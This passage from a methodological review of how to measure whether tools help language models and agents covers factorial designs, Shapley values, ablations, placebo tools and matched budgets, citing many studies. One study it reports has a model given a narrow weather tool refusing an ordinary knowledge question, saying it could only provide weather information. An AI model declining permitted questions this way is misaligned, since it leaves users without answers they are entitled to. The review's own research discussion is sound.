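The results from Pati and colleagues partly fit this pattern. For six proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the tool added an average of about 8 percentage points on the easier puzzles and 28 on the harder ones. GPT-5.5, the best of them without tools, rose from 87.6% to 91.7% on the easier set and from 66.9% to 80.9% on the harder one. Its 14-point gain on the harder set was smaller than Claude Opus 4.7's 35-point gain, partly because GPT-5.5 had fewer failures left to fix. As models improve, a tool's contribution to a given task may therefore grow at first, as they get better at using it, and shrink later,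 as they become able to do the task without it.

The benchmark's designers admitted a puzzle to the harder set only if at least one leading model failed it, which may exaggerate the difference between the two sets. If those failures came from runs without tools, the selection itself would have lowered the no-tool scores.

Tools can also replace a model's own reasoning. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained the most from the solver on the harder puzzles, going from 18.5% to 70.5%. It ran without extended thinking, the setting that lets a model reason at length before it answers, and Pati and colleagues argue that the solver supplied the missing computation. Without the solver, Sonnet correctly judged in 72% of cases whether a solution existed, but it seldom produced a valid one. If this explanation is correct, Sonnet would gain less from the solver with extended thinking on, so reports of a tool's uplift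 should always state the model's reasoning settings.

### The tool is there but does not help

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an irrelevant tool makes a difference even though the model can ignore it. The study used 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas, each with its own tool. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as a request for the current weather in Paris, which needed a weather lookup. The other was on the same subject but outside the tool's function, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

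Six models answered the questions that didn't need the tool without it, with it, and with it after a successful tool call earlier in the conversation. They also answered the questions that did need the tool, to check that they could use it. On the questions that didn't need the tool, accuracy fell from 98.2% without it to 63.5% when it was available.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the unnecessary tool | Trials in which the model called it |
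|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Of the 2,945 answers that were correct without the tool, 1,056 became wrong with it, so s is about 36%. Only 55 answers were wrong without the tool, so r could have little effect on the total. Because the tool can't answer these questions by itself, the whole 34.7-point fall is a negative interaction.

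Unnecessary calls explain some of the damage to Llama but very little of the damage to Flash-Lite, which rarely called the tool. In one example, without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues infer that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. A short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's general knowledge raised the pooled rate to about 88%, which supports this inference. But the instruction also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions that did need the tool, from 95.4% to 86.8%.

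An earlier tool call in the conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 lost answers, but it also led to wrong answers in 232 cases that had stayed correct when the tool was introduced. The average rate therefore changed much less than the individual answers did.

The study ran each question once per condition and reports no confidence intervals. The model that graded the answers also belongs to the same family as three of the six models tested. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fall from 99.4% to 23.4%. It is less certain how far the finding applies to newer models, since two of the six were almost unaffected. The questions were also the worst case for a tool, because it could never help with them.

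### Models that call tools too often

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) define overuse as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is enough or when the call yields no new information. They gave models school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a standard test. They classed a problem as simple for a given model if that model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and as complex otherwise. For the six most advanced models, access to tools lowered average accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on complex ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. These models called tools about equally often on both, 0.53 times per simple problem and 0.58 times per complex one.

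Part of that pattern may be a statistical artefact. A problem that a model solves half the time will sometimes land in the complex group after an unlucky set of attempts, and the model would probably do better on a second set even without a tool. Likewise, it would probably do worse on problems that landed in the simple group by luck. To avoid this, researchers could sort the problems with one set of no-tool attempts and measure the baseline with another.

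A second analysis by Zeng and colleagues is much less exposed to this problem, because they sorted problems by the model's success rate over 1,024 attempts without tools. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tools helped most on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time alone, and lowered accuracy on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time. This supports the idea that tools can make a model fail on problems it would usually get right.

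The study attributes overuse of tools to models misjudging what they know, and to training that rewards correct final answers regardless of how many tool calls they took. When the researchers changed the reward to favour fewer calls, tool use fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, without loss of accuracy. This kind of hindrance can therefore change from one version of a model to the next, and estimates of it may soon be out of date.

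### Models that ignore a good answer

A tool can also return the right answer without affecting the outcome. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026), agents with different pieces of information had to agree on a plan, such as how to divide tasks among a team. They could call a solver that calculated the best plan from their current estimates of the situation. The score was the plan's value as a percentage of the best possible.

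In the task-allocation problems, the solver's last proposal to GPT-5.1 scored 96.67 on average, while the agents' final decisions scored 76.06. GPT-5.1's final plan never matched the solver's proposal exactly, while GLM-4.7 adopted the proposal in 12% of cases and Qwen3-Next-80B in 22%. Exact matching is a strict test, since two different plans can be equally good, but GPT-5.1's changes made the plans worse by about 20 points on average. The researchers read the records and found agents redoing the calculation themselves and getting a worse result.

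The solver produced nearly optimal plans that the agents discarded. A comparison of only the final scores would suggest that the solver was useless, because GPT-5.1 scored 80.28 without tools. For Qwen3-Next-80B, however, the solver's own proposals averaged only 58.56. The study also found that weaker models sometimes gave the solver wrong estimates, so its plans were optimal for the wrong situation. An experiment has to record and score the tool's output separately from the final answer to tell these failures apart.

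Models did not always ignore the solver. GPT-5.1 adopted its proposal in 86% of cases in a simpler menu-planning task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 53 to 81 in task allocation when it had tools. All the models ran with internal thinking disabled and with a single agent design, so other set-ups might give different results. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also finds wide differences between models. When a tool and the model's memory disagreed, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the tool in 44.3% of its outputs, while several smaller models did so in under 1%.

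### Better answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can help on one measure and hinder on another. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Yet among problems with correct final answers, a judge model preferred the reasoning written without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. The solutions written with Python also omitted slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions, 48.8% against 46.2%. With Python, models sometimes tested many cases and treated the pattern as a proof.

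These average differences are small, and Claude Opus 4 was an exception, since the judge preferred its Python-assisted solutions. The reasoning gap grew with the number of tool calls, but this may be because models make more calls on harder problems. Still, a study of written plans or proofs could find that tools hinder a model even when a study of final answers finds uplift.

### What a tool makes reachable within a budget

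Lin and Xu argue formally that tools expand what a model can do. They compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a tool. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full sequence of the model's text and any tool output. The model's empirical support is the set of trajectories it produces with at least some small probability ε. Their theorem states that, for some ε and some family of problems, the tool-equipped model's set contains every trajectory in the text-only model's set, plus others.

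The proof first shows that the tool-equipped model loses nothing, because it can always decline to call the tool and write what the text-only model would have written. It then shows that the tool-equipped model gains something, using a hypothetical function that assigns each input a fixed, random string of m binary digits. The tool can look up the string, but the text-only model has to guess it, with a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being right. If the tool-equipped model produces a correct trajectory with probability P, the text-only model produces it with probability P × 2⁻ᵐ. With 20 digits, that is about a millionth of P, and a suitable ε lies between the two.

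Most real computations are not random, so a text-only model could in principle work through them step by step. But the model has a limited budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out every check takes many millions. For any fixed budget, some problem is too large to work through in text but can still be solved by a program that fits. Lin and Xu extend this reasoning informally to search engines, checkers, external memory and chains of tools, including tools whose output varies.

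The argument assumes that the model knows how to call the tool and has the same underlying abilities in both conditions. It counts tokens but not running time, even though a very short program can run for years. It also shows only that suitable problems exist, not how common they are or how much the success rate rises on a typical task.

The claim that nothing is lost is the weakest part. The proof shows only that the tool-equipped model can still produce each text-only trajectory with a probability above zero, but the theorem needs that probability to stay above ε. This difference matters because a model can lose correct answers that it is still able to give. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, Flash-Lite could have answered as before and usually didn't call the unnecessary tool, yet it lost about three-quarters of its correct answers.

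Lin and Xu's experiments show large gains and few losses. They tested two versions of Qwen3-8B on 512 difficult mathematics problems: one trained to use Python and the ordinary text-only version. On a single attempt, the tool-using version solved 51.3% of the problems and the text-only version 35.9%. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures rose to 82.0% and 68.4%. Within those attempts, only the tool-using version solved 15.4% of the 512 problems, and only the text-only version solved another 1.8%. The tool-using version kept an advantage of about 9 percentage points on problems that depend more on insight than on computation. But it had also received extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training.

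Even a perfect version of the theorem would concern only pMT and pM, but synergy also depends on pT. In the random-string problem, the model alone almost never succeeds, and the model and tool together always do. The synergy then depends entirely on whether the user can run the function without the model. A user who can will succeed every time with the tool alone, so the interaction contrast is close to zero. For a user who can't, pT is also close to zero and the contrast is nearly 100 points.

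## Switching tools on and off in agent experiments

Researchers can give an agent the same task repeatedly with different tools, because it starts each attempt afresh unless someone gives it a record of the last one. This is much harder with people, who learn from each attempt. Changing an agent's tools also takes little more than an edit to its configuration. Agent experiments therefore suit a full factorial design well, which tests every combination of components.

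### Planning a full factorial experiment

Researchers first choose components they can remove without breaking the rest of the agent. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, the researchers could switch off access to logs, team discussions and issue trackers. They had to leave the command line on because the agent used it to reach those tools, and the file-editing tool on because the task required it.

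In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: a planning instruction, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The tool component included the command for submitting an answer, so switching it off removed that command too. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the average score was 0.204 with the tool component and 0.043 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu acknowledges that the missing command explains part of this gap, so the result overstates what the tool itself contributed.

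Researchers also have to decide what "off" means. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept every module, such as planning or reasoning, in place. For "off", they ran the module on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and for "on", they ran it on the model under test. Their effects therefore measure the gain from improving a module rather than adding one.

The next step is to run every combination of components, switched on or off, on the same tasks. Two components give 4 combinations, three give 8 and ten give 1,024. Everything else should stay fixed, including the model, the instructions, the limits on steps and tokens, and the scoring. Instructions are the hardest to hold constant because each tool needs a description, and the wording can affect the results. When Liu wrote the same components in three different ways, the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly between wordings,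 with correlations between 0.14 and 0.49.

The researchers can then calculate each component's main effect, which is the average change from adding it across all settings of the others. They can also calculate its effect when a second component is on and when that component is off. These are its conditional effects, and the difference between them is the interaction. With three or more components, the researchers average the conditional effects and the interaction over the settings of the remaining components.

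### A complete table from mathematics

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to a harmless task. An agent built on GPT-5.2 had to translate theorem statements from English into code for Lean, a proof-checking program, but it didn't have to prove the theorems. The researchers used 400 graduate-level theorems, 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra.

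The experiment switched three tools on and off. The translator, a small model called Herald that was trained to write Lean code, supplied a draft. The compiler feedback tool ran the agent's whole translation through Lean and returned any error messages. The search tool looked up names and definitions in Lean's mathematics library, or searched the web. The task description and general guidelines stayed the same, and only the list of available tools changed.

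A translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it as valid code and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original meaning.

| Translator | Feedback | Search | Valid code | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| On | Off | Off | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| Off | Off | On | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| On | Off | On | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| Off | On | Off | 91.50% | 61.25% |
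| On | On | Off | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| Off | On | On | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| On | On | On | 89.50% | 60.50% |

The main effect of feedback is the average of the four faithfulness rates with feedback (60.6%) minus the average of the four without it (28.3%), which is +32.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 28.7 to 35.9. The same calculation gives +6.8 points for search (3.6 to 10.0) and +0.9 for the translator (−2.1 to 4.0). Each main effect uses all 3,200 graded translations, with 1,600 on each side of the comparison. This is the main advantage of a factorial design, since splitting the 3,200 translations among three separate experiments would have left each with only a third of the data.

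Search helped substantially only when the agent had no feedback and so couldn't compile its work. Without feedback, search raised faithfulness by 13.25 points when the translator was off and by 11.5 when it was on, an average of 12.4. With feedback, the gains were 0.75 and 1.75 points, an average of 1.2. The interaction between search and feedback, calculated before rounding, is −11.1 points.

Studies can use different formulas for the interaction, so their values may not be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues report the full difference between the two conditional effects, which matches the interaction contrast. Many textbooks halve this difference, and a regression that codes "on" as +1 and "off" as −1 gives a coefficient one quarter as large. The same data could therefore give an interaction of −11.1, −5.6 or −2.8.

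Logs of the agent's tool calls help explain the interaction. With the translator off, adding search to feedback cut compiler runs from 1,496 to 1,050 across the 384 theorems with complete logs. The agent seems to have looked up names that it would otherwise have discovered through error messages. An experiment that measured compiler runs would therefore have found a clear benefit from search.

Search also affected the share of translations that were valid code, raising it by 19.5 points without feedback but lowering it by about 4 points with feedback. Because the effect changes sign, this is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

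The translator's effect on faithfulness also changed sign when feedback was added, from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 2.0, an interaction of −5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a draft may anchor the agent to a poor starting point. But the 2-point loss is only 16 fewer successes in 800 attempts, which could easily be chance, and they give no interval for it.

### Where the Lean results could mislead

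GPT-5.2 wrote the translations and was also one of the two judges, so the judging was not fully independent. The other judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more lenient and passed nearly everything that GPT-5.2 passed, so GPT-5.2 effectively decided which translations were accepted. A human expert reviewed 138 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed that 135 were faithful, but the expert could see the judges' scores and reviewed none of the rejected translations. If the judges wrongly rejected the same share of good translations in every condition, all the measured effects would be too small by the same factor. A bias against the style of one condition's translations would be worse, because it could create or hide an interaction.

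The tools' design also made some redundancy inevitable, because feedback and the library lookups both queried the same installed copy of Lean. A search tool that drew on an independent source might have added more once feedback was available.

The no-tools condition is the hardest to compare with the others because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer only once, while the other seven conditions used an agent that could work over several steps. Comparisons with it therefore combine the effect of a tool with the effect of extra attempts. The interaction between search and feedback can also be calculated without it, from the four conditions with the translator on, which were all agent runs. The result is 60.5 − 58.75 − 36 + 24.5 = −9.75 points, so search and feedback are still redundant, but slightly less so than when the no-tools condition is included.

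The gain from feedback also varied by subject, with 53 points in complex analysis but only about 20 in algebra and topology. The breakdown by subject gives slightly different average gains from search (10.8 points without feedback and 1.0 with it), apparently because it leaves out the one-shot runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only with no tools and with all three. Both rose from about 28% to 65.5%. This shows that the full set of tools helps other models, but not which tool was responsible, so the researchers can't conclude from it, as they do, that feedback matters most whatever the model.

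### The model and the translator together

The interactions so far are between tools, with the model always present. Testing whether the model and a tool reinforce each other also requires the tool's score without the model. Two of the three tools can't write a translation, so they would score zero alone. For feedback, the interaction contrast with the model is then 61.25 − 19.75 − 0 + 0 = +41.5 points, though this includes any benefit from extra attempts. Feedback and the model are strong complements, even though feedback and search largely replace each other.

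The translator, Herald, is more interesting because it can do the task alone. It faithfully translated 43 of the 400 theorems, or 10.75%. GPT-5.2 alone reached 19.75%, and the agent with Herald as its only tool reached 24.5%. With neither, the rate is zero because nothing is there to translate the theorems.

| Rule | Expected for the pair | Actual result minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Best single component | 19.75% | +4.75 points |
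| Independent action | 28.4% | −3.9 points |
| Additive | 30.5% | −6.0 points |

The combination did better than either part alone but fell short of the additive prediction. This counts as synergy if synergy means beating the best component, but not if it is measured by the interaction contrast. Adding the model to the translator gave a gain of 13.75 points, while adding the translator to the model gave only 4.75.

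Both departures are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the interval would be about −1 to 10.5 points for the 4.75-point excess and about −12.5 to 0.5 points for the 6-point shortfall. GPT-5.2 also scored 19.75% without tools in a one-shot setting. If it had worked over several steps, it would probably have scored higher, which would have reduced the excess and increased the shortfall.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from theorems that both the model and Herald could translate. The agent may also have discarded good drafts, as agents sometimes do with a solver's plans. Scores for each theorem would help distinguish these explanations by showing how often Herald succeeded where the agent failed.

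### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The full set of tools raised faithfulness from 19.75% to 60.5%, a gain of 40.75 points. The conditional effects don't show how much of this gain came from each tool, because a tool's effect depends on which tools the agent already has.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for dividing winnings among the members of a team. Imagine adding the tools one at a time, record how much each one adds when its turn comes, and average over every possible order. For n tools, the Shapley value of tool i is

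φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of tools in S, v(S) is the success rate with those tools, and the sum covers every set S that doesn't include tool i. Three tools can be added in six orders. A given tool comes first in two of them and last in two, so its gain in each of those positions has a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the other two, once after each of the other tools, so each of those gains has a weight of 1/6.

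| Tools already present | Weight | Feedback adds | Search adds | Translator adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 41.5 | 13.25 | 4.75 |
| Translator only | 1/6 | 34.25 | 11.5 | – |
| Feedback only | 1/6 | – | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| Search only | 1/6 | 29.0 | – | 3.0 |
| Both of the others | 1/3 | 24.5 | 1.75 | −1.5 |
| **Shapley value** | | **32.5** | **7.0** | **1.2** |

The three values add up to 40.75 points before rounding. They are close to the main effects, which average the same gains with equal weights of 1/4. Main effects don't have to add up to the total, and here they sum to 40.1 points.

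Shapley values don't test for synergy, though they divide credit fairly in a precise sense. With two components, each one's Shapley value is its separate uplift plus half the interaction contrast, so the value alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the interaction. The invented cases A and C from earlier illustrate this.

| Case | p0 | pM | pT | pMT | Model's Shapley value | Tool's Shapley value | Interaction contrast |
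|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 27.5 | 22.5 | +25 |
| C | 10 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 27.5 | 22.5 | −35 |

The Shapley values are identical, although the components reinforce each other in case A and largely replace each other in case C.

Yang and colleagues claim that Shapley values capture the interactions between an agent's modules. This is true only in that the interactions affect the values. The calculation averages them in, so one can recover them only from the separate success rates. In *AgentSHAP*, which applies the method to tools, Horovicz (2025) is more careful and lists the failure to measure synergies as a limitation.

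Horovicz also uses an unusual v(S), the similarity between the agent's answer with the tools in S and its answer with every tool available. This doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so a tool that reliably spoiled the answer would get a high score, because removing it would change the text a lot. Shapley values computed this way measure how much each tool influences the answer, whereas a study of uplift needs values based on success rates.

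### Removing one tool at a time

Most papers on agents use leave-one-out ablation. The researchers test the full system, then remove one component at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and measure how much performance drops. With n components this takes n + 1 conditions, instead of the 2ⁿ needed to test every combination. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) is typical. The full agent succeeded on 89% of 35 tasks, and removing the step that condensed long logs lowered this to 51%. The researchers held the model, the task description and the budget fixed, but ran each variant only once.

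Leave-one-out ablation is useful for measuring what the full system would lose without a component, but it can be badly misleading about components that duplicate each other, because when one is removed, the other still does the same job. In the Lean study, removing search from the full agent lowered its score by only 1.75 points, from 60.5% to 58.75%, although search added 13.25 points when it was the only tool. Removing feedback lowered the score by 24.5 points, and removing the translator raised it by 1.5. The three changes sum to a loss of 24.75 points, much less than the 40.75 points that the three tools together added.

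When components depend on each other, the error goes the other way, and adding up the losses from removing each one overstates their joint contribution. In the invented two-step task, removing either component lowers success from 64% to 16%, a loss of 48 points. The two losses add up to 96 points, but the components together add only 60.

If removing a tool barely lowers an agent's performance, the tool may be useless, or the language model may be able to do the same job itself. *MADE* (2026) tests agents on the search for new materials. Removing the programs that generate candidate structures made little difference. The researchers observe that the language model could propose reasonable structures itself, which suggests that the programs were redundant rather than useless. Removing a program that ranked the candidates improved performance, so that program was probably misleading the agent.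 Neither result shows how much the programs would help a weaker model.

A related design turns off all the tools but one. *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write illustrated reports, giving them all the tools, image search alone or an image generator alone. Before training in tool use, a small model scored 75.2 with search alone and 73.6 with all the tools. After training, it scored 77.5 with search alone and 88.9 with all the tools. The difference before training is too small to trust on a set of at most 30 prompts, but the difference after training suggests that the model had to learn how to benefit from several tools. The experiment can't show how much search added to the model, because it had no condition without tools.

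Building an agent up one component at a time can similarly miss components that help only as a pair. Liu claims that results on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, show this happening, but they don't. The tool component alone scored 22%, and the tool with structured reasoning and self-reflection scored 43%. Liu says a step-by-step search would have stopped at 22% because every single addition lowered the score. But in Liu's own results, adding reflection alone raised the score to 33%, so the search would have continued and could have reached 43% by adding reasoning next.

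### When there are too many tools

Each extra component doubles the number of combinations. A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset of them, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart (statisticians call these effects aliased).

The Lean results show how serious this can be. Suppose the researchers had run only four of the eight conditions: each tool alone, and all three together. This is a standard half fraction, and each tool is on in two conditions and off in two. Feedback's main effect would come out at +32.1 points, almost the same as in the full design. The translator's would be

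(24.5 + 60.5)/2 − (61.25 + 33.0)/2 = −4.6 points

The full design estimates the translator's main effect at +0.9 points. The half fraction makes the translator look harmful because its main effect is aliased with the interaction between feedback and search, so the estimate adds half of that interaction (−5.6 points) to the translator's true effect. This error can't be detected from the half fraction's four conditions alone.

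Better fractions avoid the worst aliases, and statisticians grade them by resolution. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, explain the lower grades:

- Resolution III keeps main effects separate from each other but mixes them with two-way interactions. The four-condition Lean example is of this type.
- Resolution IV separates main effects from two-way interactions but mixes some two-way interactions with each other.
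- Resolution V separates all main effects and two-way interactions, and mixes two-way interactions only with interactions of three or more components.

A study of synergy between pairs therefore needs resolution V or higher. With five components, a resolution V design takes 16 conditions instead of the full 32, and with eight it takes 64 instead of 256. Lower-resolution designs need far fewer conditions. Lin and Stufken give an example with seven components in 16 conditions instead of 128, but five of its seven main effects are mixed with two-way interactions.

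Even resolution V assumes that three-way interactions are small, which may be wrong for agents. In Liu's HotpotQA experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the tool component alone scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. Reasoning and reflection interacted positively when the tool was present but negatively when it was absent. The three-way interaction was 0.175, with a wide interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu treats it as exploratory. In the 16-condition design, this effect would have been mistaken for an interaction between planning and memory.

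Some experiments must include exactly k of the available components in every run, perhaps because longer prompts confuse the model. They can't use ordinary fractional factorial designs, because most of the usual combinations are forbidden. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, construct alternative designs in which every component appears about equally often, and so does every pair. These designs can help researchers find the most useful components, but they can't measure uplift over having no components, because every run includes some.

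*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proposes a method for experiments on cells. The researcher sets a probability for each treatment, and each cell receives a random combination rather than one chosen in advance. For an agent, this would mean switching each tool on or off at random before each attempt, then using regression on all the attempts to estimate the main effects and interactions.

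In a first round, giving every treatment a probability of 1/2 is provably close to optimal, whatever the highest order of interaction that the researcher includes. In later rounds, the researcher can adjust the probabilities to fill gaps in the data. Limiting the order of the interactions reduces the number of quantities to estimate. Ten tools have 1,024 combinations, but a model with only main effects and two-way interactions has 56 quantities to estimate, including the baseline.

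Random assignment is convenient but slightly less accurate than a good fractional design. In a simulation with eight treatments, 64 observations and no true interactions, Shyamal and colleagues found an average squared error of 0.16 for random assignment and 0.14 for a resolution V fractional design. Random assignment is most useful in biology, where assembling each chosen combination is laborious. Combinations of tools are easy to set up for a software agent, so a fractional design is usually the better choice when the list of tools is fixed.

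The theory also assumes the units are alike, but tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing each task under several random combinations and including the task in the regression.

Either design can serve as a first stage. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used a 16-condition fraction to find which of five training settings mattered, then studied interactions in a separate experiment with fewer settings. Uplift researchers could likewise screen many tools, then test the most promising one in all four conditions, with and without the model. The screening stage should include two-way interactions, because a tool that helps only alongside another may have a main effect close to zero.

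## What else changes when a tool is added

The Lean study kept its instructions fixed and changed only the list of tools, but its no-tools condition also allowed just one answer instead of several steps. Most comparisons have more differences. A model with a tool usually gets more turns, longer instructions and a new output format, and it may trigger different safety filters. Any of these can change the score, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

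| What changes with the tool | Usual error in the tool's measured gain | Design that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| More turns and tokens | Too high | A no-tool condition with the same budget |
| The tool-calling format | Too low | A placebo tool, alongside a plain no-tool condition |
| A requirement to write code | Too low | Matched tasks with and without the requirement |
| Poor set-up of one condition | Against the neglected condition | Equal tuning, with logs of tool use |
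| Answers that search can find | Too high | New tasks, or blocked sources |
| Refusals | Either direction | Separate records, scored in more than one way |

### More turns and more computation

An agent with a tool writes a draft, reads the output and tries again. If the no-tool model answers only once, the comparison attributes any gain from revising to the tool. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) compared models that could search and run code over several steps with a baseline that had to answer directly from the question and its image. The tool runs had no common limit on tokens or tool calls. This comparison shows how much the full setup helps a user, but it probably overstates the tools' share of that benefit.

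A model that runs code can also inspect the result and revise its program, so adding the tool can give it more attempts. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to recover a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Without tools, accuracy on the next term collapsed as the formula grew longer, but models that could write and run code avoided the collapse. Comparing these two conditions doesn't separate the benefit of running code from the benefit of another attempt. One way to separate them is to add a no-tool iteration control, in which the model gets the same number of turns and reviews its own work where it would otherwise call the tool.

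An agent can use more computation with tools than without them even when the number of turns is the same, so researchers should also count tokens. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, counted them for two agents that answer questions about images by writing code. One, DeepEyesV2, generated an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 when prompted not to use them. Tools gave neither agent a consistent advantage in accuracy. Extra computation should favour the tool condition, so it can't explain why the tools didn't help.

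The same study shows how a comparison can also give extra attempts to the no-tool side. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of two no-tool settings: the same agent with tools forbidden, and a separately trained text-only model. The no-tool side therefore had two attempts at each problem, and two settings that each independently solved only 74% of these problems would together solve 93%. Guo and colleagues report a similar pattern for the first setting alone, so the overlap is probably real, but the 93.2% figure exaggerates it.

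Matching budgets is also difficult. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested whether several cooperating agents work out value-added tax better than one. To match budgets, the researchers gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples. This used about 11% more tokens and raised accuracy by one percentage point, leaving the single agent 6.5 points behind. With only 40 cases, the researchers had to call the result inconclusive under their preregistered rule. A longer prompt is also a poor substitute for more attempts. A no-tool model needs extra budget in a form it can use, such as more drafts or longer reasoning. Plotting each condition's score at several budgets is more informative than comparing the conditions at one matched budget.

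### Placebo tools

A placebo tool looks and behaves like the real one but returns nothing that helps with the task. It holds the format, the instructions and the number of turns constant, so the difference in performance between the two comes from what the real tool returns.

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a calculator this way on school arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

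| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 90.7 | 91.4 | 85.4 |
| Tool-calling format, no tool | 86.8 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| Placebo calculator | 48.8 | 50.9 | 30.6 |
| Working calculator | 76.6 | 75.8 | 52.1 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 14 points lower with the working calculator than with no tool, but 28 points higher than with the placebo. The comparison with no tool shows whether to provide the calculator, while the comparison with the placebo shows how much the calculator's output contributes once the model is working in a tool-calling loop.

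The second figure would be a misleading estimate of uplift, because the placebo itself made performance worse. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 cases with the working calculator that it failed with the placebo, but it had solved 744 of those by ordinary reasoning, so the calculator was mostly making up for losses that the loop had caused. The size of the loss also depends on the task. On questions that required finding facts in a text, these models scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points lower with the full set of tools than with ordinary reasoning. The three models are also well behind the current frontier, so newer ones may lose less.

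A more convincing placebo returns plausible output. In *CrashGym* (2026), agents make decisions about simulated market crashes and can first run up to eight experiments. The placebo always returns the same packet of statistics, taken from a different simulated market, with all the measured differences set to zero. The agent therefore receives general information about crashes but none about its own market. However, a model may believe plausible output and be misled. A placebo that disables or misleads the model makes the real tool look better by comparison, so a no-tool condition is still necessary.

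### Tasks that start to require code

Adding a code interpreter often changes the task from explaining how to analyse some data to writing a script that runs. A model that understands the science but makes programming errors will score lower with the tool, and the experiment will underestimate how much the model and tool together could help a user who can fix the script.

*Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) introduced DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks, to separate scientific reasoning from the ability to run code. Some of the tasks form matched pairs that test the same science with and without code. Several frontier models scored near the ceiling on the version without code and near the floor when they had to run code. The ranking of the models could also reverse. Code tools could be counterproductive on tasks that depended mainly on reasoning.

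If this holds generally, a low score on an agentic biology test is a poor measure of what a model knows. But the evidence is only two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning, and the researchers call it preliminary. Two pairs can show that such a collapse happens, but are too few to estimate how often.

DISSECT varies whether the task requires code. An uplift study should also vary whether the model has an interpreter, which gives four conditions. If the interpreter raises scores when code is optional but scores stay low when code is required, programming is the obstacle.

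Questions that a model gets right without a tool but wrong with it need a similar comparison. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), models answered questions with and without a geochemistry simulator. With the simulator, GPT-5.2 missed 43.6% of the questions it had got right without it, while Claude Sonnet missed 13.5% and Claude Opus 16.7%. Models also miss some questions they had previously got right when they repeat a test under the same conditions. A second run without the tool would show how many, and only the losses beyond that number should be attributed to the tool.

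### When one condition gets less care

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Researchers tend to do more of it for the condition that interests them, usually the one with tools, which leaves the baseline score too low. The score with tools can also be too low if a faulty connection stops the model from using them.

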